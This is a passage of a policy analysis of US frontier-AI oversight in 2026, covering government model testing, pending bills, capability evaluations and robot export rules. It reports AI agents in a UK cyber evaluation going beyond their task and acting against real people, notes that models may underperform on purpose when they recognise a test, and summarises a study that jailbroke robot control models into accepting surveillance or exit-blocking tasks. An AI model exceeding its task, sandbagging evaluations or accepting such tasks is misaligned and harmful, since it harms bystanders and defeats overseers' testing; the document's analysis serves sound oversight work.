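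The reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A start-up with 1,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need to run them continuously for about three years to reach that figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Developers would have had to disclose large training runs planned for the next six months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts, and the department never finalized the rule.

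The order sought reports about a model and gave officials no power to stop its release. Reporting started early, which helped because a foreign government may want to steal a model's weights long before the developer sells access to it. But officials had to rely largely on tests the developer ran itself.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubt that this law would support compulsory vetting of models. The act lets officials gather information from companies, including by inspecting their books and records, mainly to find weak points in defence supply chains. Requiring a company to hand over a working model goes much further. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject two other legal bases for vetting, emergency economic powers and the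 Communications Act of 1934.

### What companies give CAISI

The present system began with agreements between developers and what is now CAISI, the AI testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic reached theirs in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

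Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after their public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, or none. Suppose a model normally refuses to write a program that breaks into a bank's computers. If officials tested only the public version, they would learn that it refuses, but not whether it could write the program if someone got around the safeguards. They can test that more directly with a version that has no safeguards.

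Specialists from other agencies may join CAISI's evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which could matter if, for example, officials wanted to test a model against a copy of a military network whose design was secret.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not say in its announcement whether developers hand over the weights or let officials use the model on the company's servers. This matters to developers worried about theft. NIST also gave no standard list of documents that must accompany a model.

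CAISI cannot forbid a release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported in May that officials were not blocking models, though their reviews could influence how and when models were released. NIST describes the expected result as "voluntary product improvements".

### What Executive Order 14409 added

In a White House order on June 2, 2026, President Trump gave the NSA a leading role in reviewing AI models. Section 3 gave officials from the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring a model's hacking ability. Before designating a model as a covered frontier model, the NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

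The same agencies had to design the voluntary framework for early access. The framework also lets a developer work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next, so that these partners can use it to better defend critical infrastructure.

The government's 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give its model to selected banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 15, the government's access could begin on August 2. Officials would have had the model for more than ten weeks by the time the public got it.

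The order doesn't list questions for developers. It provides for access to the model, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property, but doesn't define access. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), access could mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's own service, runs a copy inside a government system, or has it test classified networks.

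The NSA can designate a model even if the developer declines to give access, because it may assess any model it can obtain. Officials share the assessment with the developer only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that companies can neither see nor contest the NSA's benchmark. Designation imposes no duty under the order, so a company that ignored it would suffer little immediate harm. It could still be awkward for the company if customers learned that the NSA considered its model unusually dangerous and that officials had not examined the model before release.

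The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the separate problem that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can easily catch a mistake in the benchmark. The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while officials keep the final decision. This would take extra time, but it seems a sensible use of laboratories that already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money.

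Section 3 also bars officials from using it as the basis for compulsory licensing. The clause doesn't stop them from using other laws, such as export controls, against a particular model, so Defense One's description of it as an explicit prohibition on compulsory licensing is slightly too strong.

### How 90 days became 30

The access period was the most disputed part of the draft order. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group, President Trump was due on May 21 to sign a version that allowed up to 90 days. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The order he signed twelve days later allowed up to 30 days.

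A developer that releases a major model every four months would have had one under government review about three-quarters of the time with a 90-day period, and about a quarter of the time with the 30-day one. The delay also puts the developer at a disadvantage, because a competitor might release a similar model in the meantime. Agencies worry about having too little time, because testers may need weeks to find a model's most dangerous abilities. Ball and Frazier, writing a month before the order, suggested a voluntary period of two or three weeks.

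BGR Group's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry and considered the order otherwise much the same as earlier drafts. That seems right, since the government still sets the threshold, helps choose the trusted partners, and can ask for a model before anyone else outside the company has it. The order doesn't address what happens if officials have found something worrying on day 30 but want more time, though since access is voluntary, they would presumably have to ask the company.

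On August 3 the White House announced that the voluntary safety tests were final, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that officials gave no immediate details of how they would measure models or report the results. At a meeting with developers the next day, the White House excluded open-weight models.

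Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He described many conversations with developers but didn't name any company that had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that companies had begun submitting models through the programme.

In early December the administration's AI task force agreed on an end-of-month deadline for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to a headline from the financial news service Newsquawk. The companies also committed to deadlines for internal safety controls. If the headline is accurate, officials are now asking developers to show how they manage a model, in addition to letting the government test it. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

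### Is the review voluntary in name only?

Critics argue that a large developer cannot really refuse. Hess (2026) listed this among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, before the framework was final. Critics usually give three reasons, which differ a good deal in strength: the government's power as a customer, industry norms, and developers' fear of a stricter law.

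**Procurement.** The government has used its purchasing power against an AI company. When Anthropic refused to relax its limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only AI tool permitted in classified settings. According to the Washington Examiner, SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google then signed agreements for classified work.

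But the Pentagon was not punishing Anthropic for refusing a security test. Anthropic had agreed to government testing in 2024, and the Pentagon acted against it anyway. The government's leverage also has limits. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the action, and the NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep using the company's Mythos model experimentally. The episode shows that officials could make refusing a test expensive for a company that sells to the government, but not that they have done so. This kind of pressure would have little effect on a developer with no government customers.

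Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become the standard by which everyone is judged. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine gives the earlier example of NIST's cybersecurity framework, which is voluntary in many contexts but gains force once auditors, insurers and customers expect companies to follow it.

Five leading American developers already have testing agreements with CAISI, so a sixth company that refused would stand out. Ball and Frazier imagine the headline after an attack: "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate". This pressure is real for frontier companies but weaker for developers of open-weight models, since the White House has left those models out.

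The comparison with the cybersecurity framework is also imperfect, because that framework is public. An insurer can hardly require a customer to meet the NSA's threshold when neither is allowed to see it. A company that accepts testing because its customers like it is responding to ordinary commercial pressure, which doesn't make a programme compulsory.

Cooksey reports a general fear that the voluntary system will later become mandatory. Ball and Frazier think developers should cooperate because a working voluntary system is the best way to avoid a mandatory one.

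Some of the largest developers have asked for a law, so although they would presumably dislike some laws, they are not simply trying to escape legislation. On June 2, OpenAI published a proposal to write existing and pending state AI rules into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). About a week later, Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block or delay dangerous models, Quartz (2026) reported.

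A strict law also doesn't look imminent. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" completing its process. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said a bill from Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. By early December, Newsquawk had relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put that bill on hold.

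The critics' best evidence is what the administration did in June, when it cut off foreigners' access to one Anthropic model and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. Officials did not need section 3 to apply this direct pressure. They have since lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, which had also blocked parts of the NSA from using the company's Mythos 5 model. A developer that remembers this might well agree to a 30-day test, hoping to avoid harsher treatment.

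The review is legally voluntary, but refusing it probably becomes riskier as a developer's models become more powerful. A start-up with an unremarkable model can ignore the framework, but OpenAI or Anthropic would be taking a considerable risk by doing so.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main bill before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would replace some of this uncertainty with written duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and LegiScan lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The duties depend on a developer's size, and each row of the table adds to the duties in the row above.

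| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months; disclose owners |
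| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

A report on a new model would have to describe its intended uses, any restrictions on them, and the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outsiders took part. A risk is broadly considered catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

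Developers would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control over the model. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The FRONTIER Act would require a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years. The developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without providing this ownership statement. CFIUS and the Department of War use the same percentage, but their reviews start with an event, such as an investment or an application to sell a robot.

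The licensed evaluators would have the most access to a company. They could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and they would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A large developer's annual auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

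The bill also allows for early releases to selected partners. A developer that supplied a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publishing its report until the wider release if it first sent the report to the Commerce Department. This would fit well with the trusted-partner stage in Executive Order 14409, because officials would have the developer's own risk assessment while partners tried out the model.

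According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither CAISI nor the NSA has that power now. The bill doesn't require developers to give a model to the NSA.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would have outside evaluators assess companies' models and practices. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them.

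The developer could pay its evaluator, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a rule requiring evaluators to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The payment rule does little to prevent this, since a developer can choose a lenient evaluator without tying the fee to the outcome.

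Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would also find it hard to act on what it learned. It could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the bill doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

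There is a fair argument for involving a court, especially after an administration has restricted a company's models at short notice. But a court that had to settle technical questions from scratch might take longer than the emergency allowed. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model, and AI that automates AI research.

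Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its October legislative text that overrides state laws. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that some congressional offices had requested the text, that he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its intended task. Lawmakers therefore have reason to treat the October version as a poor guide to what the company will finally support.

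### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

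The FRONTIER Act borrows much of this, adds compulsory audits and disclosure of owners, and shortens the usual deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to three. A young company that had spent $2 billion on training but earned only $100 million would count as large under the federal bill but not under California's law. The federal approach seems better, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers.

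SB 53 gives California no power to block a model, and national security agencies do not receive the reports. According to Hashim, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override SB 53.

### Do any of these reach models that control robots?

The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 would rarely apply to a robot-control model. Both cover only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general outputs and adapt to a wide range of tasks. Fernhill's control model was trained on warehouse data and moves boxes, so it does not meet that definition. A start-up is also very unlikely to have used enough computing power to pass the threshold.

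The answer is less certain if Fernhill starts with somebody else's model. Suppose it downloads an open general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, then spends a few weeks training it to control a humanoid robot. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training as well as later fine-tuning, so Fernhill might cross the threshold without much computing of its own. The result would probably not count as a foundation model if the robot still only moved boxes, but the case for covering it would be much stronger if the robot could cook, clean and repair machinery on request. If the Act did cover the model, Fernhill would have to publish a report on it, but the company would be far too small to need an auditor.

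The FRONTIER Act would already cover a large developer that used its general frontier model to run robots, and the developer might have to include the robots in its risk assessments. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder or assault if a person did it. But the harm must reach the catastrophic threshold in a single incident. A fault that made thousands of robots dangerous at once might qualify, but one robot that injured a worker or a fleet that secretly filmed its customers would not.

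The threshold could also miss more models over time. Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, but the bill lets officials raise the 10^26 threshold and not lower it. Anthropic's June proposal used 10^25.

Executive Order 14409 focuses on hacking ability, so it would rarely apply to a robot-control model. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model over biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but not over most of what could go wrong with a robot. CAISI's agreements are more flexible because its remit covers commercial AI systems in general, but Fernhill has no such agreement.

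A less prominent Senate bill, Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), is the most likely to apply to robots. It has no computing threshold and isn't limited to general-purpose models. It covers any model that performs very well, or could be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A new board of officials and outside experts would determine which capabilities qualify.

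Developers of such models would have to give the NSA access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. They would also have to register the model with NIST. A developer that failed to give access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The fine would continue as long as the model was available without security guidance from the NSA, although the bill calls that guidance voluntary and sets no deadline for issuing it.

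The bill covers what a model could be modified to do, and a model that steers a heavy machine quickly and safely around people could perhaps be modified to steer it towards them. Fernhill could argue that a model for moving boxes is no danger to anyone. The board would have to decide how much modification is too much. If it decided against Fernhill, the company would have to give the NSA a complete working copy of its control model, which it can now release without telling the agency anything.

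## How a capability claim is checked

If Senator Warner's bill became law, Fernhill would probably argue that nobody could turn its box-moving model into anything dangerous. Officials would need a way to check this capability claim, which is a developer's statement to a reviewing agency about what its system can or cannot do.

### Why a developer's word is not enough

Companies tend to overstate what a system does when they sell it and understate its dangers in security filings. Fernhill's brochure might promise customers a robot that works a full shift without help. Its CFIUS notice might call the same robot an early product with limited autonomy, since officials will worry less about a foreign investor seeing something that barely works. Comparing a company's sales claims with its filing is an easy first check, which is one good reason for CFIUS to ask for the slides the company showed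 its investor.

A developer can also be honestly wrong about what its AI model can do. The model's abilities emerge from training rather than being programmed one at a time, so the developer discovers them by testing, as an outsider would. If Fernhill has never tried to make its robot chase somebody, its statement that the robot can't is only a guess.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can prove | Main weakness |
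|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | What the developer tested and will vouch for | The developer picks the tests and the results to publish |
| Technical documents | What the system contains, and sometimes what it lacks | The product may differ, and documents can't settle how a trained model behaves |
| Staged demonstration | That the system did one task at least once | Rehearsal, hidden help and unseen failures |
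| Agency test with direct access | How the system performs on tasks the agency chose | The result depends on the tasks, the effort and the version |
| Field trial | How the system performs in ordinary use | It is slow, and nobody may attack the system during the trial |

A developer's report is often the most detailed of the five. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes using internal tools to run automated attacks on the model, and concludes that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can test for longer than any agency and knows where earlier models failed, but its assessment is not independent because it built the attacking tools, chose the comparison and wrote up the results.

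Documents are better than tests at proving that something is absent. If Fernhill's wiring diagram shows no microphone, and an engineer who opens up a robot finds none, then the robot can't record conversations. Watching the robot, for however long, would be weaker proof. The method doesn't work for AI models, because nobody can check what a model can do by reading its weights.

A field trial catches problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a reflective floor that interferes with the sensors. But it provides little evidence of how the system would withstand a deliberate attack, because six months in a warehouse without an incident may only mean that no capable attacker was interested.

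### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI didn't need an agreement with the developer, though it does need one to test an unreleased American model. It ran the model on rented cloud chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommends.

CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed itself to the benchmarks in advance so that it couldn't choose them by their results. Two were not public, which matters because a model may have seen public test questions during training. These are some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

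| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 | No score |

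DeepSeek reported that its model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the science questions, DeepSeek's model nearly matched Opus 4.6, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported result there to make sure it had set the model up properly. The model fell further behind on tests that DeepSeek's report left out. A developer can therefore make a model look more capable than it is even if every number it publishes is correct.

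To get a single figure for the lag, CAISI borrowed a method from exam marking. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale where 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

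The eight-month figure is an average across five fields, and it depends on which tests are used. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared models on cyber tasks and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about equal to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. For a reviewer worried about hacking, five months may be the more relevant estimate. CAISI's hacking score for DeepSeek V4 Pro is also slightly uncertain, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the 285 challenges.

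CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, so some readers will suspect it of wanting to find a large gap. Choosing the benchmarks in advance is a good but incomplete answer to that suspicion. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, because publishing the questions would spoil the test.

The evaluation measured ability and cost but did not check for a backdoor or test whether the model resists manipulation. NIST's earlier report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, did cover security weaknesses and censorship in older DeepSeek models. A buyer who wants to put a Chinese model inside a robot would probably care more about those findings than about results on abstract puzzles.

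### The British test on a simulated company network

The AI Security Institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. An early range called The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

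The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. Its designers also left no deliberate way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That makes it a better test than most, because the model had to find weaknesses the designers didn't know about rather than flaws they had planted.

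The institute tested three OpenAI models and published the results on December 1. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The network was hard enough that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

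Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack: the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The lack of security staff may matter most, since an intruder whose activity is easy to notice risks being removed from a real network. How much the setup error helped is hard to judge without repeating the test.

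Testing without safeguards is a fair choice for a security review. It shows what someone who stole the weights might do, because the thief could try to strip the safeguards out. To learn what a customer could do with the public version, officials would have to leave the safeguards on and try to get round them.

Even with these reservations, the test shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into a reasonably well-protected company network when it has network access and faces no opposition. The National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

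Realistic tests can also do harm. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, and in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) it announced that it would limit internet access more tightly, monitor tests live and rethink how it designs evaluations. It resumed most testing around October 1. Safer tests may be slightly less like real attacks, but the added safety seems worth it.

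### Why a failed test does not prove that a capability is absent

GPT-6.2 Astra's success proves that it has an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures prove much less, for several reasons.

The simplest way a test can miss a capability is by chance. Suppose a model can break into a certain network one time in ten. It would fail 12 independent attempts in a row about 28% of the time, and a reviewer might then record that it can't break in. But a criminal who ran the same model 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

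The testers may also have stopped too early. A model that works step by step often does better with more computing, and Infosecurity Magazine noted that this might be true of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute let models use up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on its harder hacking challenges. CAISI set a limit of one million on its own challenges, but it weights tokens by type, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A foreign intelligence service would have no particular reason to stay within either limit.

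A result also applies only to the version tested. A few weeks after its first test of Mythos Preview, the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also passed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had passed it when Digital Watch published *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* shortly before, so an official who concluded from that report that AI couldn't attack industrial controls would have been out of date almost immediately.

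Finally, a low score may understate what the model can do. The model may refuse a task it could do, which is why testers want versions without safeguards. A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose, and testers can't distinguish that from inability by the score alone.

Testers can reduce the doubt by running more attempts, spending more on each and giving the model better tools. They should also report how hard they tried. "The model failed in 50 attempts at $500 each" is more useful to a reviewer than "the model cannot do this", because the reviewer can judge whether a likely attacker would spend more.

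### Testing autonomous weapons

The most demanding published test requirements for robots apply to weapons. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive from the Department of Defense (now the Department of War), covers weapons that can select and attack targets with varying degrees of independence. It requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing, both during development and in operational conditions.

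Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the system does what its users need. A gun turret could pass verification but fail validation if its users need it to work in fog and the specification left that out. Operational testing then puts the weapon in conditions like those in which troops would use it. The directive calls for confidence that the weapon will work as intended against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it, so the testing resembles a security test much more than an ordinary reliability test.

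Humans must also be able to step in if the weapon starts behaving in unintended ways, according to the summary of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. To check this, testers would need to cause a fault or jam the radio link and see whether the operator could still stop the weapon, since a demonstration under good conditions would hardly prove it.

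Some weapons, mainly highly autonomous ones that could kill, also need approval from senior officials. The Deputy Secretary can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need". Breaking Defense (2023) reasoned that, by early 2023, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. The written rules are strict, but the public can't easily tell how officials apply them.

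The directive may already have changed. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, so a developer should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 wording. Congress has also considered writing some of the testing rules into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with lawmakers.

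None of this would apply to Fernhill's humanoid, even if the Army bought it to move boxes, because the directive excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons. If the Army mounted a gun on the robot, the directive could apply even if its control model hadn't changed.

### What Blue UAS checks

For ordinary military drones, the Defense Department keeps an approved list called Blue UAS (for "uncrewed aircraft systems"). The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, set it up in 2020 so that each military unit wouldn't have to vet drones for itself.

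Assessors check where sensitive parts, such as the flight controller, radio, camera and ground control software, come from, because federal law bars the military from buying drones with critical parts from China and certain other countries. They also test the drone's cybersecurity, including whether an outsider could break into it or intercept its data.

This goes further than the application for a Conditional Approval, which doesn't routinely call for test results. The Blue UAS checks are less informative about autonomy, because a drone could have acceptable parts and a secure radio link and still fly into a tree when its navigation software misreads a shadow.

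### The robots that had human help

On October 10, 2024, Tesla showed its Optimus humanoids to guests at a film studio in California, where the robots walked about, served drinks, played games and chatted. Bloomberg later reported that employees had controlled some of the robots' actions remotely, although the robots used AI to walk. Guests also recorded a voice from one robot saying that a human was assisting it. Many viewers had taken the event as evidence that Tesla had built a robot that could handle a crowded party by itself.

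The event proved that the machines could balance near people and handle a cup, which are real achievements in hardware, but it didn't prove that software could decide what to do with the cup.

A robot run by a skilled operator can look very much like one run by a good control model, so watching more closely wouldn't have shown which was in control. A reviewer could instead choose the task on the day, so that nobody could rehearse it, and record all the robot's network traffic. Cutting the connection would be unfair to a robot whose control model legitimately runs on a distant server. In that case the reviewer would have to inspect the server to see whether a program or a person was sending the commands.

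Hidden remote control means that a robot is less capable than it looked, which matters to an investor. For a security agency, it also means that people elsewhere can see through the robot's cameras and move its arms, which is the danger officials cited when they barred foreign-produced robots. A company that exaggerated its robot's autonomy might therefore also be hiding a way to take it over.

### Attacking a robot's control model

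The incidents behind the July listing mostly concerned firmware and network connections, but a control model can also be a weak point. In 2024, researchers led by Alexander Robey at the University of Pennsylvania published *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, which tested robots that take instructions through a language model. Their program kept rephrasing a forbidden request until the model accepted it. They tried it on a Unitree Go2 quadruped, a wheeled robot and a simulated self-driving system. It often had a 100% success rate in getting the systems to accept tasks such as covert surveillance or blocking an emergency exit.

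That work shows that safeguards against harmful words don't reliably prevent harmful movements. However, it tested the part of the system that interprets instructions, not the part that places the feet. Fernhill's model receives commands from warehouse software and may never process a sentence, so rephrasing a request might not affect it. An attacker could instead try printing a pattern on a box that makes the robot misjudge where a person is standing.

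A useful test of Fernhill's claim would start by narrowing it. "Our robot is safe" is too vague to test, but testers could check the claim "our robot stops within half a metre of a person, even if someone has tampered with one camera". With direct access, they could try thousands of cases in simulation, repeat the worst ones on a real robot with a dummy in its path, and then watch the robot for a few weeks in a working warehouse. They would also have to decide how to handle updates. If Fernhill sends its robots a new control model every month, the results of a six-week test would apply to a model the robots no longer use.

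## What export controls and patent secrecy orders require

Export controls and patent secrecy orders apply to the technology itself, regardless of who owns the company or where it buys its parts. Export officials decide who may receive a design, and a secrecy order can stop inventors from describing their invention.

Suppose Fernhill designs a new knee actuator so it no longer has to import one. An American engineer and a colleague at the British subsidiary invent it together. Another engineer in the American office is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and a factory in Taiwan will build the prototypes. Fernhill needs to know who may see the drawings.

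### Classifying the actuator

The State Department controls exports of military items listed on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls other sensitive goods, software and technology, mostly through the Commerce Control List. An ordinary commercial actuator that is on neither list would be classified as EAR99, and Fernhill could send it to most countries without a licence.

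Companies usually classify their own products. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises them to use an item's general characteristics to find its category on the Commerce Control List, and then match its particular functions to an entry. Self-classification is quick and free, but a company that misclassifies a product is responsible for every shipment it made without a required licence.

The main Commerce entry for robots, 2B007, covers only robots that are built to work around explosive munitions, can withstand very high doses of radiation, or operate above 30,000 metres. Fernhill's humanoid does none of these things, but it could still need a licence because of something inside it, such as a thermal camera, a very precise motion sensor or encryption software.

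If Fernhill can't decide, it can ask the government in one of two ways.

| | Classification request | Commodity jurisdiction request |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Commerce Department | State Department |
| Question | Which Commerce entry fits the item? | Is the item on the Munitions List? |
| Identification | Model or part number, manufacturer, any earlier classification | Name, model number, manufacturer, any earlier ruling |
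| Technical details | Specifications and a description of what the item does | Dimensions and materials, how it connects to other parts, what it does and how well |
| Background | The entry the company thinks is right | Original purpose, military funding, sales to military and civilian buyers |
| Time for an answer | 14 calendar days | No fixed limit, but the applicant can ask for faster handling after 45 days |

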